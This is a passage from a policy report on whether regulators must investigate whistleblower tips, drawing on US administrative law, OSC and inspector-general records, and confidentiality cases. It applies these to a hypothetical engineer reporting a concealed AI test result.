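BaFin reported a fourfold increase in tips in 2022. This is encouraging evidence that people are willing to report, but BaFin had restructured its contact point partly to cope with growing numbers, so the restructuring may not have caused the increase. The increase also doesn't show how BaFin handles the tips. PwC's *ESMA publishes its follow-up report to the Fast Track Peer Review* notes that ESMA has followed up on its recommendations, but adopting recommendations doesn't guarantee that staff will act on the next warning. Better evidence would be how quickly tips about false accounts now reach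 BaFin's accounting staff, and how often those staff check them with someone outside the company.

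## US laws that compel an agency to look into a report

US courts generally will not order a federal agency to enforce the law, and they usually will not order one to investigate either. Nobody who warned the SEC about Madoff, for example, could have made it investigate him. Congress can override this default by passing a statute that requires an agency to look into reports, as it has for federal employees who report wrongdoing in government and workers who report hazards at their workplace.

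### Why courts leave refusals alone

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death in Oklahoma and Texas asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections. The FDA had approved the drugs for medical purposes, but the prisoners said nobody had tested them for executions and that untrained staff might cause a slow and painful death. The FDA refused because it considered its jurisdiction unclear. It said that even if it had jurisdiction, it would not act, because it generally pursued such cases only when there was a serious danger to public health or a blatant scheme to defraud.

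After the FDA refused to take enforcement action, an appeals court ordered it to carry out its statutory duty, but the Supreme Court reversed. Federal law excludes from judicial review any decision "committed to agency discretion by law". The Court held that an agency's refusal to enforce is presumed to fall within this exclusion.

The Court reasoned that an agency must judge whether a violation occurred, whether it would win, and whether its staff would be better used elsewhere, and that it knows more about these questions than a judge does. The Court also noted that an agency that declines to act usually isn't using force against anyone's liberty or property, which is what courts most often protect people from. Finally, it compared the decision to a prosecutor's choice not to indict, which courts have long left to the executive.

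These reasons have less force when nobody has read the report, but the Court applied the presumption to investigations as well as to enforcement.

Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but rejected the presumption, which he thought conflicted with the rule of law. He would have let courts review refusals while deferring to any agency that gave an acceptable reason. He accepted the FDA's reason, which was that it considered other problems more pressing. Under Marshall's approach, an agency could still turn down the AI engineer's report about the missing test run, but it would need a reason it could defend in court.

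### Wording that overcomes the presumption

Congress can rebut the presumption by giving an agency guidelines for using its powers. The Court's example was the union election law in *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975). Under that law, when a union member complains, the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate such complaint" and must sue if he finds probable cause to believe that someone broke the law. The FDA's statute only "authorized" investigations. Mandatory wording may not be enough if it appears in a penalty provision. The FDA's statute also provided that violators "shall be imprisoned" or fined, but the Court refused to read this as a duty to prosecute every violator.

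The prisoners also relied on a policy statement in which the FDA said it was "obligated" to investigate some unapproved uses of drugs. The Court found the statement vague and noted that it was attached to a rule the FDA never adopted. The Court did not decide whether an agency's own rules could ever give courts a standard to enforce. The NRC's allegation directive is far more precise than the FDA's statement, but an alleger who sued under it would still have to persuade a court that an agency's own rules can provide such a standard.

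The Supreme Court also left open whether courts could review two situations. In one, the agency refuses to act solely because it believes it lacks jurisdiction. In the other, it adopts a general policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its statutory responsibilities. If a federal agency told the engineer that it had no power over dangerous models, she might have a better chance in court than if it told her that it had no staff to spare, which gives agencies a reason to cite staffing.

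Lawyers still dispute how far the presumption extends. Sunstein (1985), in *Reviewing Agency Inaction after Heckler v. Chaney*, set out several grounds on which courts could still review a failure to enforce. *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, finds that the Supreme Court has never established complete guidelines for reviewing agency inaction. *Heckler* interprets a federal statute, so it does not settle whether a California court would review a failure to act by the state's attorney general. But SB 53 does not specify how the attorney general must respond to a report, so the court would have little to enforce.

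### The duty to investigate federal employees' disclosures

The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) is an independent federal agency that protects government employees from retaliation and receives their reports of wrongdoing. Section 1213 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Provisions relating to disclosures of violations of law, gross mismanagement* (2023), sets out its duties toward the people who make these reports. Under this section, current and former federal employees and job applicants may report a breach of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A danger can therefore qualify even if no one has broken a rule.

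OSC must review every such disclosure and decide within 45 days whether there is a substantial likelihood that it reveals wrongdoing of these kinds. If there is, OSC must promptly send the information to the head of the agency concerned, who must investigate and report back in writing within 60 days. OSC can agree in writing to a longer period, and the law sets no maximum. OSC can require an investigation only when the whistleblower has worked for or applied to that agency, or is a federal employee who learned of the problem through her job.

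The agency head must review and sign the report, which must describe the investigation, summarise the evidence, list any apparent violations and state what the agency has done or plans to do. The whistleblower receives a copy and has 15 days to comment. OSC then decides whether the findings "appear reasonable" and may request a supplemental report. It sends the agency's report, the whistleblower's comments and any comments of its own to the President and the relevant congressional committees. If the agency misses its deadline, OSC must send the President and those committees the original allegations and a statement that the agency failed to report.

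When OSC does not find a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing, it can still pass the disclosure to the agency if the whistleblower consents. The agency must then explain what it is doing, but it does not have to investigate. If OSC does not pass the disclosure on, it must tell the whistleblower why and name other offices she could try. She therefore gets an answer in every case except when the agency refers evidence of a crime to the US Attorney General, in which case she does not receive the agency's report.

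Section 1213 goes further than the EU's duty of "diligent" follow-up because it requires an investigation and a signed report on it. But it gives whistleblowers no procedure for suing. A court might order OSC to make an overdue decision, since the statute sets a deadline, but it would be much less likely to overturn OSC's judgment that a disclosure was too weak.

The engineer works for a private company, so she cannot use section 1213 to trigger an investigation of her employer. But if she reported to a federal agency and an official there saw colleagues close her report unread, that official could disclose this to OSC as gross mismanagement. The head of the agency might then have to investigate how staff had handled her report. Employees of California's attorney general could not use section 1213 this way, because they work for the state.

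### What OSC does with the disclosures

The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) sends very few disclosures to agency heads. The figures below come from its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and the percentages are calculated from those figures.

| Fiscal year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disclosures | 928 | 1,237 | 1,757 | 2,535 |
| Referred to agency heads for investigation | 27 | 19 | 28 | 23 |
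| Referrals as a share of new disclosures | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Agency reports sent to the President and Congress | 74 | 70 | 43 | 49 |
| Substantiated in whole or in part | 45 | 44 | 34 | 30 |
| Not substantiated | 29 | 26 | 8 | 17 |

The reports OSC passes on in one year often respond to referrals from earlier years, so the 30 substantiated disclosures in 2025 did not come from that year's 23 referrals.

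POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks* cites a law firm's count of 27 referrals in 2025, slightly above OSC's own figure, as evidence of a "stunning decrease in oversight". The share of disclosures referred did fall sharply, but the number of referrals stayed within its usual range while disclosures nearly tripled in three years. Perhaps most of the additional disclosures were weak or outside OSC's remit. Or OSC may be able to handle only about 25 referrals a year, and its staff may have applied a stricter standard as more disclosures arrived. Someone would have to reread a sample of closed disclosures from 2022 and 2025 to find out.

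OSC's independence is also in dispute. The advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) notes that the White House removed the heads of OSC and other oversight bodies while disclosures were rising. An acting special counsel has led OSC since March 2025. OSC replied in Government Executive (2026) that its staff work impartially and that inaccurate information about the agency discourages employees from using their lawful options. The referral figures can't settle the dispute because they don't show which disclosures OSC turned down.

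OSC usually meets its deadline. In 2025 it decided 97 percent of disclosures within 45 days, although the number of late ones rose from 19 to 78. GAO's *U.S. Office of Special Counsel* (2004) found that between 1997 and 2003, when the limit was 15 days, OSC met it only about 26 percent of the time. Congress extended the limit to 45 days in 2017. This measure shows only how quickly staff decide, and they can decide quickly by closing nearly every disclosure.

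The agencies that OSC asks to investigate are much slower. GAO's *Office of Special Counsel* (2018) found that OSC granted an average of 2.7 extensions per referral in fiscal 2016, and that these cases took 1.8 years on average. OSC did not tell whistleblowers how long agencies were likely to take. GAO recommended that it do so, and OSC agreed.

In October 2024, OSC began publishing the number of agency reports past the 60-day mark. Hampton Dellinger, then the special counsel, complained in OSC's *Transparency Proposal Update* (2024) that investigations too often took years. FEDweek's counts by department from the first list add up to 39, more than OSC had referred in all of fiscal 2024. OSC planned further publicity for referrals more than 90 days old, according to its *Special Counsel Provides Update on Implementation of OSC's Transparency and Accountability Proposal* (2025). Publicity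 is about the only pressure that section 1213 provides, since the penalty for a late report is a letter to the President and Congress. If an inquiry into a dangerous AI model took 1.8 years, the company would probably have replaced the model before the inquiry ended.

### When an agency investigates itself

Section 1213 puts the accused agency in charge of the inquiry, which is the obvious objection to it. The Office of Special Counsel's *Summaries of cases closed under 5 U.S. Code § 1213(g)(2)* includes a complaint that an office in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division was late in deciding discrimination cases. Officials from the same division reviewed the complaint. This was one of the less formal referrals, which are made with the whistleblower's consent, but the law doesn't require an outside investigator for formal referrals either.

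Agencies confirm many allegations against themselves. From 2022 to 2025, they substantiated about two-thirds of the disclosures they reported on. In one case, employees of the Mine Safety and Health Administration revealed that it had falsely listed active mines in US Pacific territories as "abandoned", which let it avoid legally required inspections. The investigation confirmed this and found that the agency had given Congress misleading inspection rates. In another, the Agriculture Department confirmed that a research centre had broken elevators, broken fire suppression equipment and no running water in places.

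The two-thirds figure is less impressive because OSC refers only the disclosures it already considers likely to be true. The successful cases also tend to involve facts that are hard to deny, such as whether people are working in a mine, which an investigator can check by visiting. A visit would not settle a dispute about the settings of an AI test, so an agency that wanted to clear itself could do so more easily.

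Section 1213 provides some protection against a whitewash. It makes the head of the agency responsible for the investigation, who may have little reason to defend a distant office, and the whistleblower can point out errors before Congress sees the report. The protection is weakest when the allegation concerns the agency head. OSC can call the findings unreasonable and ask for more, but section 1213 does not let it take over the investigation.

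### Inspections after a worker's complaint

Section 8(f) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 imposes a duty on an agency that inspects other organisations, which is closer to an AI regulator's position. Employees or their representative can ask OSHA to inspect a workplace if they believe a breach of a safety or health standard threatens physical harm or that there is an imminent danger. They must submit a signed, written complaint that sets out the grounds with "reasonable particularity".

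If OSHA finds reasonable grounds to believe that the violation or danger exists, it "shall make a special inspection" as soon as practicable. If it finds no such grounds, it must tell the employees so in writing. OSHA gives the employer a copy of the complaint no later than the inspection, but must leave out the employees' names if they ask. If a complaint does not meet these conditions, OSHA can ask the employer for a written answer, much as the NRC does with a request for information.

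OSHA itself judges whether the grounds for an inspection are adequate, so it can avoid one by finding that they are not. Its duty also ends with the inspection, and it need not penalise anyone. For imminent dangers, however, another section of the Act lets an employee who may be injured sue if the Secretary of Labor arbitrarily fails to ask a court to stop the danger. Obligations that the person at risk can enforce are the strongest kind, and they are rare.

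The engineer could not use section 8(f) to report the missing test run, because the Act covers workplace hazards to workers, not a product's risks to the public. But a legislature could write a similar law for AI, which might require an inquiry when an employee signs a specific account of a concealed test result and the agency finds reasonable grounds to believe it. Anonymous reports would need a different rule, since a signature reveals the engineer's identity to anyone at the agency who handles the complaint.

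### Suing a regulator for money

Investors have also tried to hold regulators liable after losing money. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some claims against the US government for its employees' negligence, but it excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", even if officials abused their discretion. In *Molchatsky v. United States* (2013), a federal appeals court in New York dismissed Madoff investors' claims against the SEC on this ground. The judges expressed their dislike of the SEC's conduct but held that Congress meant to shield an agency's choices about how to investigate.

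Frankfurt courts rejected Wirecard investors' claims against BaFin for a different reason. German law makes the state liable when an official breaches a duty owed to the person who suffers the loss. BaFin owed no such duty to individual shareholders because, under its governing statute, it acts only in the public interest. The American exclusion depends on whether officials had a choice, so a more specific duty to investigate could help a claimant in the United States, who would still have to meet the other conditions for liability. It would achieve little in Germany unless the duty was also owed to individuals.

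Damages would be a poor remedy for the engineer in any case. She usually suffers no loss when an agency ignores her report, and people harmed by a dangerous model would have to prove that a proper inquiry would have prevented the harm. Fear of liability might also lead officials to spend time documenting weak reports instead of pursuing strong ones.

### What a minimum review would cost

Suppose a law required four hours of work on every report: one hour each to read it, speak to the whistleblower, check one important fact with an independent source, and write down the decision and the reasons. An official who works 2,000 hours a year could review 500 reports in that time.

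| Agency | Reports in a year | Hours at four per report | Full-time staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC (2024) | 261 | 1,044 | 0.5 |
| OSC (fiscal 2025) | 2,535 | 10,140 | 5 |
| SEC (fiscal 2025) | 53,753 | 215,012 | 108 |

The real numbers would be higher, because officials take leave and have other duties. Even so, the NRC could easily staff such a review, and it already does much more. The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) could probably manage it. OSC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification and Performance Budget Goals* puts its Disclosure Unit at about 10 full-time staff in fiscal 2026. However, those staff also have to assess agencies' reports, and OSC warns of "growing challenges in meeting statutory deadlines". Its budget has not risen since fiscal 2024.

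The SEC could not look into every tip without a large increase in staff. Two people sent about 12,000 of its tips in fiscal 2025. At four hours each, those tips alone would take 48,000 hours, or a year's work for 24 full-time officials. Its Office of Market Intelligence had 24 non-supervisory attorneys in April 2024. A duty to look into every tip would need an exception for repetitive reports, like the one the EU Directive allows.

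An office for AI reports would probably receive a number of reports closer to the NRC's than to the SEC's, because few people work on the most advanced models. If it received 200 reports a year, the minimum review would take 800 hours, less than half of one official's working year. Inquiries would take far more time. If 10 of those reports each needed 400 hours of technical work, the office would need two more people who could read test logs.

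### Whether investigation should be mandatory

The case for discretion is strongest at the later stages. An agency that must fully investigate every plausible report cannot reserve staff for the most serious ones, and anyone with a grievance can direct its work. Officials who cannot meet such a duty may also conduct superficial inquiries, which can be worse than none, as they were with Madoff. A duty also does not guarantee that an agency will act on many reports. The Office of Special Counsel has a duty and refers about 1 percent of disclosures, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission examines most allegations under a procedure it wrote.

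But the NRC can rewrite that procedure, and an agency with no duty to read reports can stop reading them without telling anyone. Section 1213 at least requires OSC to decide by a set date and to explain why when it doesn't pass a report on. This adds little work for an agency that receives few reports. The usual objection, that courts know less than agencies about how to use agency staff, doesn't apply to a rule that only requires an official to read a report and give reasons.

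On balance, a legislature should make review and written reasons mandatory for AI reports, require an inquiry once there are reasonable grounds, and leave the decision to bring a case to the agency. It is harder to settle who should judge whether the grounds are reasonable. OSHA judges this itself, and an overworked agency has an incentive to find that they are not. Section 1213 removes that incentive by having OSC decide and another agency investigate. Copying this for AI would require a separate office whose staff have enough technical knowledge to recognise a serious report, and governments already struggle to find such people for one office.

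## What inspectors general and audit offices find

A duty to review every report does not help a whistleblower whose report the agency has lost. In February 2021, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received a complaint about Abbott Laboratories' infant formula plant in Sturgis, Michigan. FDA staff did not pass it to anyone who could investigate until June 2022. These dates are public because the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, reviewed the agency's records and interviewed its staff for an audit, *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* (2024).

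### Two complaints about one plant

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 February 2021 | The whistleblower's attorney sends a complaint to the Department of Labor |
| 19 February 2021 | The Department of Labor forwards it to the FDA's whistleblower inbox |
| 20–24 September 2021 | The FDA makes a routine inspection of the plant |
| 21 October 2021 | FDA district staff receive a second, similar complaint from the same person |
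| 22 December 2021 | The FDA interviews the whistleblower |
| 30 December 2021 | The FDA tells Abbott that inspectors will arrive on 3 January, then postpones the visit |
| 31 January 2022 | The inspection begins |
| 14 February 2022 | The second complaint reaches the FDA's senior leaders |
| 17 February 2022 | Abbott recalls some of its formula, having stopped production at the plant |
| 7 June 2022 | The FDA finds the first complaint and sends it to the office that investigates |

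The FDA's national consumer complaint coordinator is supposed to watch the whistleblower inbox, but the post was vacant from January 2020 until a permanent coordinator started on 1 August 2021. During the vacancy, officials filled in alongside their other jobs, and one of them archived the first complaint by mistake. Nobody found it until a press inquiry prompted a search ten months after the new coordinator started.

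The FDA therefore inspected the plant in September 2021 without knowing what the whistleblower had alleged. On the first day, it received a report that a baby had been infected with Cronobacter, a bacterium that can kill young infants, after consuming formula from Sturgis. The staff who reviewed the report did not know that colleagues were at the plant, and the inspectors learned of the report only after they had finished.

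In October the whistleblower's attorney sent the second complaint by courier to seven FDA officials and emailed it to several people, including district staff. The FDA thinks staffing problems in its mailroom probably kept the paper copies from reaching senior leaders. District staff acknowledged the email the same day, which would have met the EU Directive's seven-day limit. But the FDA had no procedure for telling senior leaders about such a complaint, and they did not see it for nearly four months.

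The inspection began 102 days after the second complaint arrived. The FDA took 47 days to ask for an interview, which was held 15 days later because the whistleblower and the attorney had scheduling conflicts. Eight days after the interview, the FDA called Abbott, which reported a COVID-19 outbreak at the plant, and inspectors arrived 32 days after that call. The FDA classed the inspection as "mission-critical" but had set no time limit for starting such inspections during the pandemic. HHS OIG points out that nothing had prevented the FDA from inspecting the plant before the interview.

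Inspectors found signs of Cronobacter within a week of entering Abbott's Sturgis plant, and tests later confirmed it in parts of the plant that did not touch the product. The plant made roughly 16 percent of US infant formula, an estimate based on Abbott's market share and the plant's share of Abbott's output. *The FDA lost a whistleblower complaint about unsanitary conditions* (Shastri, 2024) places the plant at the centre of the nationwide shortage that followed.

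Nobody has shown that an earlier inspection would have saved a child. HHS OIG wrote in its draft that a faster response might have prevented at least four illnesses, including two deaths. The claim had some basis, since the FDA's own health hazard evaluation had concluded that four cases were linked to a common production facility. But the FDA objected that genetic tests had not matched bacteria from the plant to those from sick infants, and HHS OIG removed the claim.

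The audit also found a gap in the law that resembles the AI engineer's problem. Formula makers did not have to tell the FDA about a positive Cronobacter test if the affected product had not left their control. Abbott recorded two such results, in September 2019 and June 2020, and the FDA learned of them only during its September 2021 inspection. An employee who reported these tests might not have revealed a violation of any reporting duty, but she would have given inspectors a good reason to visit.

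### Similar failures at other agencies

The SEC also failed to record tips, even though it had a single database for them. Its ombudsman, who helps the public deal with the agency, was supposed to enter the tips she received. Instead, she told about 300 investors to file their claims themselves, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former SEC Ombudsman Misled Congress and IG, Probe Alleges* (2022). Some of them may have assumed that writing to an SEC official was enough and never filed.

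The problem came to light during SEC OIG's review of how the SEC handles tips, *The SEC Can Further Strengthen the Tips, Complaints, and Referrals Program* (2021). The office that sorts tips then had the equivalent of three full-time staff for early-stage triage, and 13 full-time and two part-time staff for late-stage triage. More staff would not have helped these investors, because triage begins only after someone has entered the tip.

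At the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Transportation Department's inspector general found that reasons, rather than reports, were missing (DOT OIG, 2023). The FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation investigates whistleblowers' safety disclosures. It also refers some hotline reports to other FAA departments and then reviews whether their investigations were sufficient. The FAA's head asked the inspector general to examine this work after a Senate committee questioned the office's independence.

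DOT OIG found that the FAA office's own investigative practices met the relevant quality standards. But the office's staff had kept no documents to support their conclusions about the investigations they had referred, so the FAA could not show that these reviews were good or consistent. NRC policy requires review boards to record the basis for every decision, which should prevent this problem if they follow it.

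The FAA found violations in about 8.5 percent of 728 whistleblower complaints from 2020 to 2023, according to the aviation magazine *Flying*'s summary of a *Seattle Times* analysis. It dismissed nearly 40 percent before the fact-finding stage, often because the complaints lacked information or repeated earlier allegations. Those can be good reasons, and the FAA disputes parts of the analysis. But without written reasons that an outsider can check, nobody can tell how many of the dismissed complaints deserved an inquiry.

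Poor records can also hide delays. HHS OIG reviewed 63 consumer complaints about formula from Sturgis, including all 48 that involved a death or life-threatening illness, and found inaccurate data in 37. In 32 cases, staff had not recorded the follow-up they planned. At the time, the FDA used the same procedures for whistleblowers' complaints.

FDA policy called for immediate follow-up on any complaint about infant formula. But staff left 40 complaints for the next routine inspection, and those waited 188 days on average, compared with nine days for the 18 marked for immediate follow-up. Some of the delay may have been reasonable, because most of the complaints arrived after the recall, when the FDA had told staff not to collect samples of recalled formula. The FDA could not show this, because it had not consistently recorded why it left complaints for routine inspections.

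Agencies also make it easy for companies to control what inspectors see. From 2019 to 2022, the FDA scheduled its annual visits to 19 of 20 formula plants for the same two weeks each year. The audit quotes a former supervisor at Sturgis, who told *Politico* that the plant "basically turned into a movie set" before audits. If an AI regulator announced when it would examine a company's test logs, the company could similarly choose which runs to have ready.

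### What agencies do with the recommendations

The FDA accepted all nine of the inspector general's recommendations, and eight were closed by July 2026, according to HHS OIG's status page. The table shows those most relevant to complaints and urgent inspections, and the one that remained open.

| Recommendation to the FDA | Status |
|---|---|
| Report regularly to senior leaders on open whistleblower complaints | Closed January 2025 |
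| Train other staff to do the complaint coordinator's job | Closed April 2025 |
| Tell inspectors at a plant about new consumer complaints in real time | Closed September 2025 |
| Set out how and when to make urgent inspections in a public health emergency | Closed April 2026 |
| Write procedures for compelling a formula recall | Open |

This is a good rate of compliance, but the FDA had begun to change before the audit. It adopted new procedures for whistleblower complaints on 9 June 2022, two days after it found the lost complaint and two years before the inspector general reported. That September it published its own review, FDA (2022), which made 15 findings. The recall and the press inquiry probably did more than the audit to produce the first reforms. The inspector general added specific tasks and kept checking on them after public attention had moved on.

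An inspector general closes a recommendation when it accepts the agency's response, which is often a written policy. HHS OIG states that it did not test whether the new complaint procedures worked. One recommendation was that the FDA keep seeking the legal power to require reports of positive tests. The FDA could satisfy it by asking Congress, even if Congress refused.

The FAA has been slower. It accepted all four of the 2023 recommendations, but two were still open in January 2026. One was to write comprehensive procedures for whistleblower investigations, and the other was to limit the duties of the office's director to those listed in a 2020 law. Congress had ordered that limit in the law itself, so the FAA had still not fully complied with the statute. It carried out other parts of the law sooner. The FAA's *Annual Report to Congress* records that it reorganised the office and named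 a whistleblower ombudsman in 2022.

The SEC's inspector general raised concerns about the agency's tip database in May 2015 and was still monitoring the redesign when it wrote its *Final Management Letter*. The SEC began using the new version in 2020. The agency was already planning a redesign in 2015, so the inspector general was not solely responsible for it, but outside pressure may have helped keep the project going.

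The evidence of improvement is better for how quickly the SEC decides on awards. Whistleblowers waited nearly four years on average for a decision before late 2019 and somewhat over a year by the time of a 2022 audit, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program Improved With More Work Ahead, IG Says* (2022). The audit, SEC OIG's *SEC's Whistleblower Program* (2022), still made eight recommendations, but most of the improvement came before them. The improvement also concerns people whose tips the SEC had already used, so it does not show that the SEC reads new tips more carefully.

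In Britain, prescribed persons still have no general duty to investigate, more than a decade after the National Audit Office pointed this out.

These cases suggest that reviews often get agencies to assign a job or write a procedure. Little is known about whether staff then treat whistleblowers' reports differently. To find out, an inspector general would have to return a few years later, draw a sample of new reports and time each step again.

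### Why reviews come late and miss things

The audit of the FDA appeared more than three years after the first complaint. Kotz's report on Madoff and ESMA's on Wirecard came after both firms had collapsed. Reviews this late can help only future whistleblowers. Reviewers also choose which files to open based on the disaster. HHS OIG looked closely at the handling of two whistleblower complaints, both from the same person about the same plant, so its audit doesn't show how many other complaints the FDA archived unread.

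A complaint can prompt a review before any disaster occurs. Travel Weekly describes a review that began when the American Airlines pilots' union complained that the airline was using unqualified pilots for test flights after major repairs and suppressing safety complaints. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA lacked adequate safeguards for overseeing such flights and responding to complaints about them. The FAA agreed to a plan to fix these problems.

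Reviewers also depend on what officials tell them. SEC OIG's *Findings Related to the Former SEC Ombudsman* (2022) reports that the ombudsman misrepresented her office's handling of tips in a written reply to the inspector general, who was checking how the SEC handled them. Bloomberg Law reports that she had also created a spreadsheet crediting her office with tips other people had entered. The inspector general discovered the misrepresentation after investigating anonymous allegations.

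Inspectors general may not fully examine a problem they notice if it falls outside a review's scope. In another management letter, from March 2021, SEC OIG warned that the SEC might need to improve how its offices receive and coordinate investors' submissions. SEC OIG had noticed the issue during two other evaluations but had not fully assessed it because it was outside the scope of both.

Some procedures go unaudited for long periods. The NRC's inspector general issued nine audits and evaluations of the agency between April and September 2025, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress*, and two in the following six months, when it reported "constrained resources". None of the 11 was about the allegation programme. The office may comment on changes to NRC directives, which could be useful if the agency rewrites its allegation process, but it neither approves nor objects to such changes,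 according to its latest report. If the agency rejects one of the office's recommendations, the dispute can go to the NRC's own chairman.

An inspector general's independence also depends on job security. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed Christi Grimm, who had issued the audit of the FDA in June 2024, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. Her office continued to track the FDA's progress after she left, but her dismissal could make a successor more cautious about criticising an agency whose leaders have the President's support.

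### Who could audit the offices that receive AI reports

In California, the State Auditor is the obvious candidate to audit how the attorney general handles AI whistleblower reports. The State Auditor is independent of the attorney general and can examine state agencies' confidential records. The office conducts audits that a statute requires or that a joint committee of the Legislature approves. SB 53 does not require an audit of the attorney general's handling of these reports, so legislators would have to request one. The law's exemption for employee reports limits public-records requests and should not prevent the State Auditor from examining the reports.

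The main uncertainty in the attorney general's annual report is that it covers only the employee reports that the office has "reviewed". The State Auditor could resolve this with an audit that counts the reports received, compares that number with the published one and finds out what happened to the rest. The State Auditor also takes complaints from state employees about government misconduct, so a lawyer in the attorney general's office who saw colleagues leave the engineer's report unread could file one.

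The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, so the European Court of Auditors could examine how well the Office runs its whistleblower channel. The Court chooses its own subjects and publishes its reports, but its recommendations are not binding. It mainly examines how the EU spends its money, and a channel with three staff may seem too small for its own audit. The Court could more easily include it in a wider audit of how the Commission enforces the AI Act. The Commission's Internal Audit Service could examine the channel sooner, though it reports to the institution it would be checking.

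The reporting channels are new, and neither the State Auditor nor the Court of Auditors appears to have audited this work yet. A first audit could take place before any accident and would require little technical knowledge. An auditor could establish when the engineer's report arrived, who read it, whether anyone asked for the logs of both runs, and what reasons the agency recorded for its decision. But the auditor would need help from someone who understood the test to judge whether the agency was right to believe the company about the missing run.

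## Investigating an AI company without exposing the reporter

An official who takes the engineer's report seriously will eventually have to ask her employer about the missing test run, and her managers may work out from the question who reported it. Confidentiality rules stop officials from naming her, but they protect her less when the question itself is enough to identify her.

### What officials must keep secret

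Article 16 of the EU Whistleblower Directive forbids authorities from revealing a whistleblower's identity without her explicit consent, except to staff authorised to handle reports. The ban also covers any information from which someone could deduce who she is. In the United States, section 21F(h)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act forbids the SEC from disclosing information "which could reasonably be expected to reveal the identity of a whistleblower", as quoted in *Going Dark(er)*, an essay on the SEC's whistleblower programme. The NRC makes a similar promise to everyone who brings it an allegation, but only in its own directive. It also offers a few sources a stronger, written confidentiality agreement.

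| Rule | Main exceptions | What the whistleblower hears |
|---|---|---|
| Article 16 of the EU Directive | A necessary and proportionate legal obligation in an official investigation or court case, for example to protect the accused's right to a defence | A warning beforehand with written reasons, unless it would jeopardise the investigation or the case |
| Section 21F(h)(2) | Disclosure that the SEC must make to a defendant in a public proceeding; sharing with prosecutors and certain regulators | The provision requires no warning |
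| NRC's standard protection | An urgent safety issue, a court order, a request from Congress or another agency, an enforcement hearing, an investigation of wrongdoing, public-records law, or the alleger's own conduct | The limits at the start, and a notice if staff release her name |
| NRC's confidentiality agreement | Similar situations, but usually only with her consent or a decision by the NRC's commissioners | Usually a call first, but not necessarily before the NRC shares her name with the Justice Department |

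The NRC's standard protection is weakest for people in the engineer's position. Its investigators may, at their discretion, name an alleger if they need to in order to pursue deliberate wrongdoing, and staff should then try to explain the decision to her. This might happen to someone who says that managers hid a test result, but is unlikely to happen to someone who reports a faulty valve.

The engineer could ask for a confidentiality agreement, which the NRC grants when it cannot otherwise get the information or when special circumstances justify it. Staff may then write to her in plain envelopes and drive rental cars to meet her. The agreement does not cover retaliation complaints. The NRC warns people who ask it to investigate retaliation that it will give their names to the employer, because it cannot find out why a company demoted a worker without naming the worker. If the engineer's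 employer demoted her because it suspected she was the source, she would have to confirm that suspicion to get an investigation.

The NRC can also warn a company in advance not to retaliate if an alleger reasonably fears it will. It does this only when the alleger is willing to be identified to the company.

Confidentiality can also shield the agency from scrutiny. *Going Dark(er)* reports growing concern that the SEC has abused its duty to protect whistleblowers' identities. An agency that refuses to discuss a report in order to protect the source also avoids explaining any failure to act on it, though an auditor with access to the file could still find the reason.

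### When the evidence identifies its source

From March 1973, Stanley Adams, an employee of the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the European Commission confidential documents about how the company sold vitamins. *Report on the Adams case* (Donnez, 1980), written for the European Parliament, says that Roche objected in particular to the Commission having four internal documents headed "Management Information" and the minutes of a directors' meeting. Few people are likely to have had all five documents. The Commission began investigating in 1974, and Swiss police arrested Adams on 31 December that year. A court in Basel later convicted him of economic espionage. His information was good, since the Commission fined Roche for abusing its dominant position and the European Court of Justice largely upheld the decision.

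Adams sued the Commission. *The price of whistle blowing* (2012) calls his suit one of the first damages claims against the European Community. In November 1985 the Court of Justice found that Roche had identified him from documents the Commission had handed to it. The Commission had also failed to warn him that Roche intended to have the informant prosecuted. But the Court held Adams responsible for half of the damage, partly because he had not told the Commission that the documents could identify him. It gave the two sides nine months to agree on a settlement (Hansard, 1986). The Commission had already voluntarily paid him £25,000 in 1980 (Hansard, 1984).

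The Court's division of blame seems hard on Adams, who did not choose what the Commission showed to Roche. Still, sources often know better than officials which people received each document. Before an agency shows the company anything, it should therefore ask the source whether it could identify them. It should also tell the source if the company starts looking for them.

A better-known American case is less clear. In April 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an SEC lawyer had exposed Peter Earle, a former trader at an affiliate of Pipeline Trading Systems. According to *Compliance Week*'s summary, the lawyer showed an executive Earle's notebook during questioning. The executive recognised the handwriting and later told colleagues, "Pete's the whistleblower."

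The SEC denied that it had exposed anyone. Brown's *The SEC and Whistleblowers* reproduces its reply, which says that executives already knew Earle had approached the agency, and that several witnesses had said so before staff used the notebook. Staff had also obtained the notes of about six traders and used some of the other traders' notes alongside Earle's. The SEC called this a deliberate decision, which the lawyer had discussed with his supervisor.

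Mixing Earle's notes with his colleagues' was sensible because handwriting shows who wrote a note, not who gave it to the SEC. But a group of six gives a source little protection, and the precaution fails if the executive knows the company never handed over that notebook. An agency can avoid this by getting a separate copy of a document from the company and showing witnesses only that copy.

According to Compliance Week, the SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that an SEC attorney had given JPMorgan's lawyers non-public information about a whistleblower at the bank, which they used against him in his case against the bank. An agency can also expose a source when it announces an award. *SEC Mistakenly Reveals Whistleblower's Employer* (Beeson, 2014) describes how the SEC included details in an award announcement that could identify the target of the whistleblower's tip.

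### Asking for the missing run

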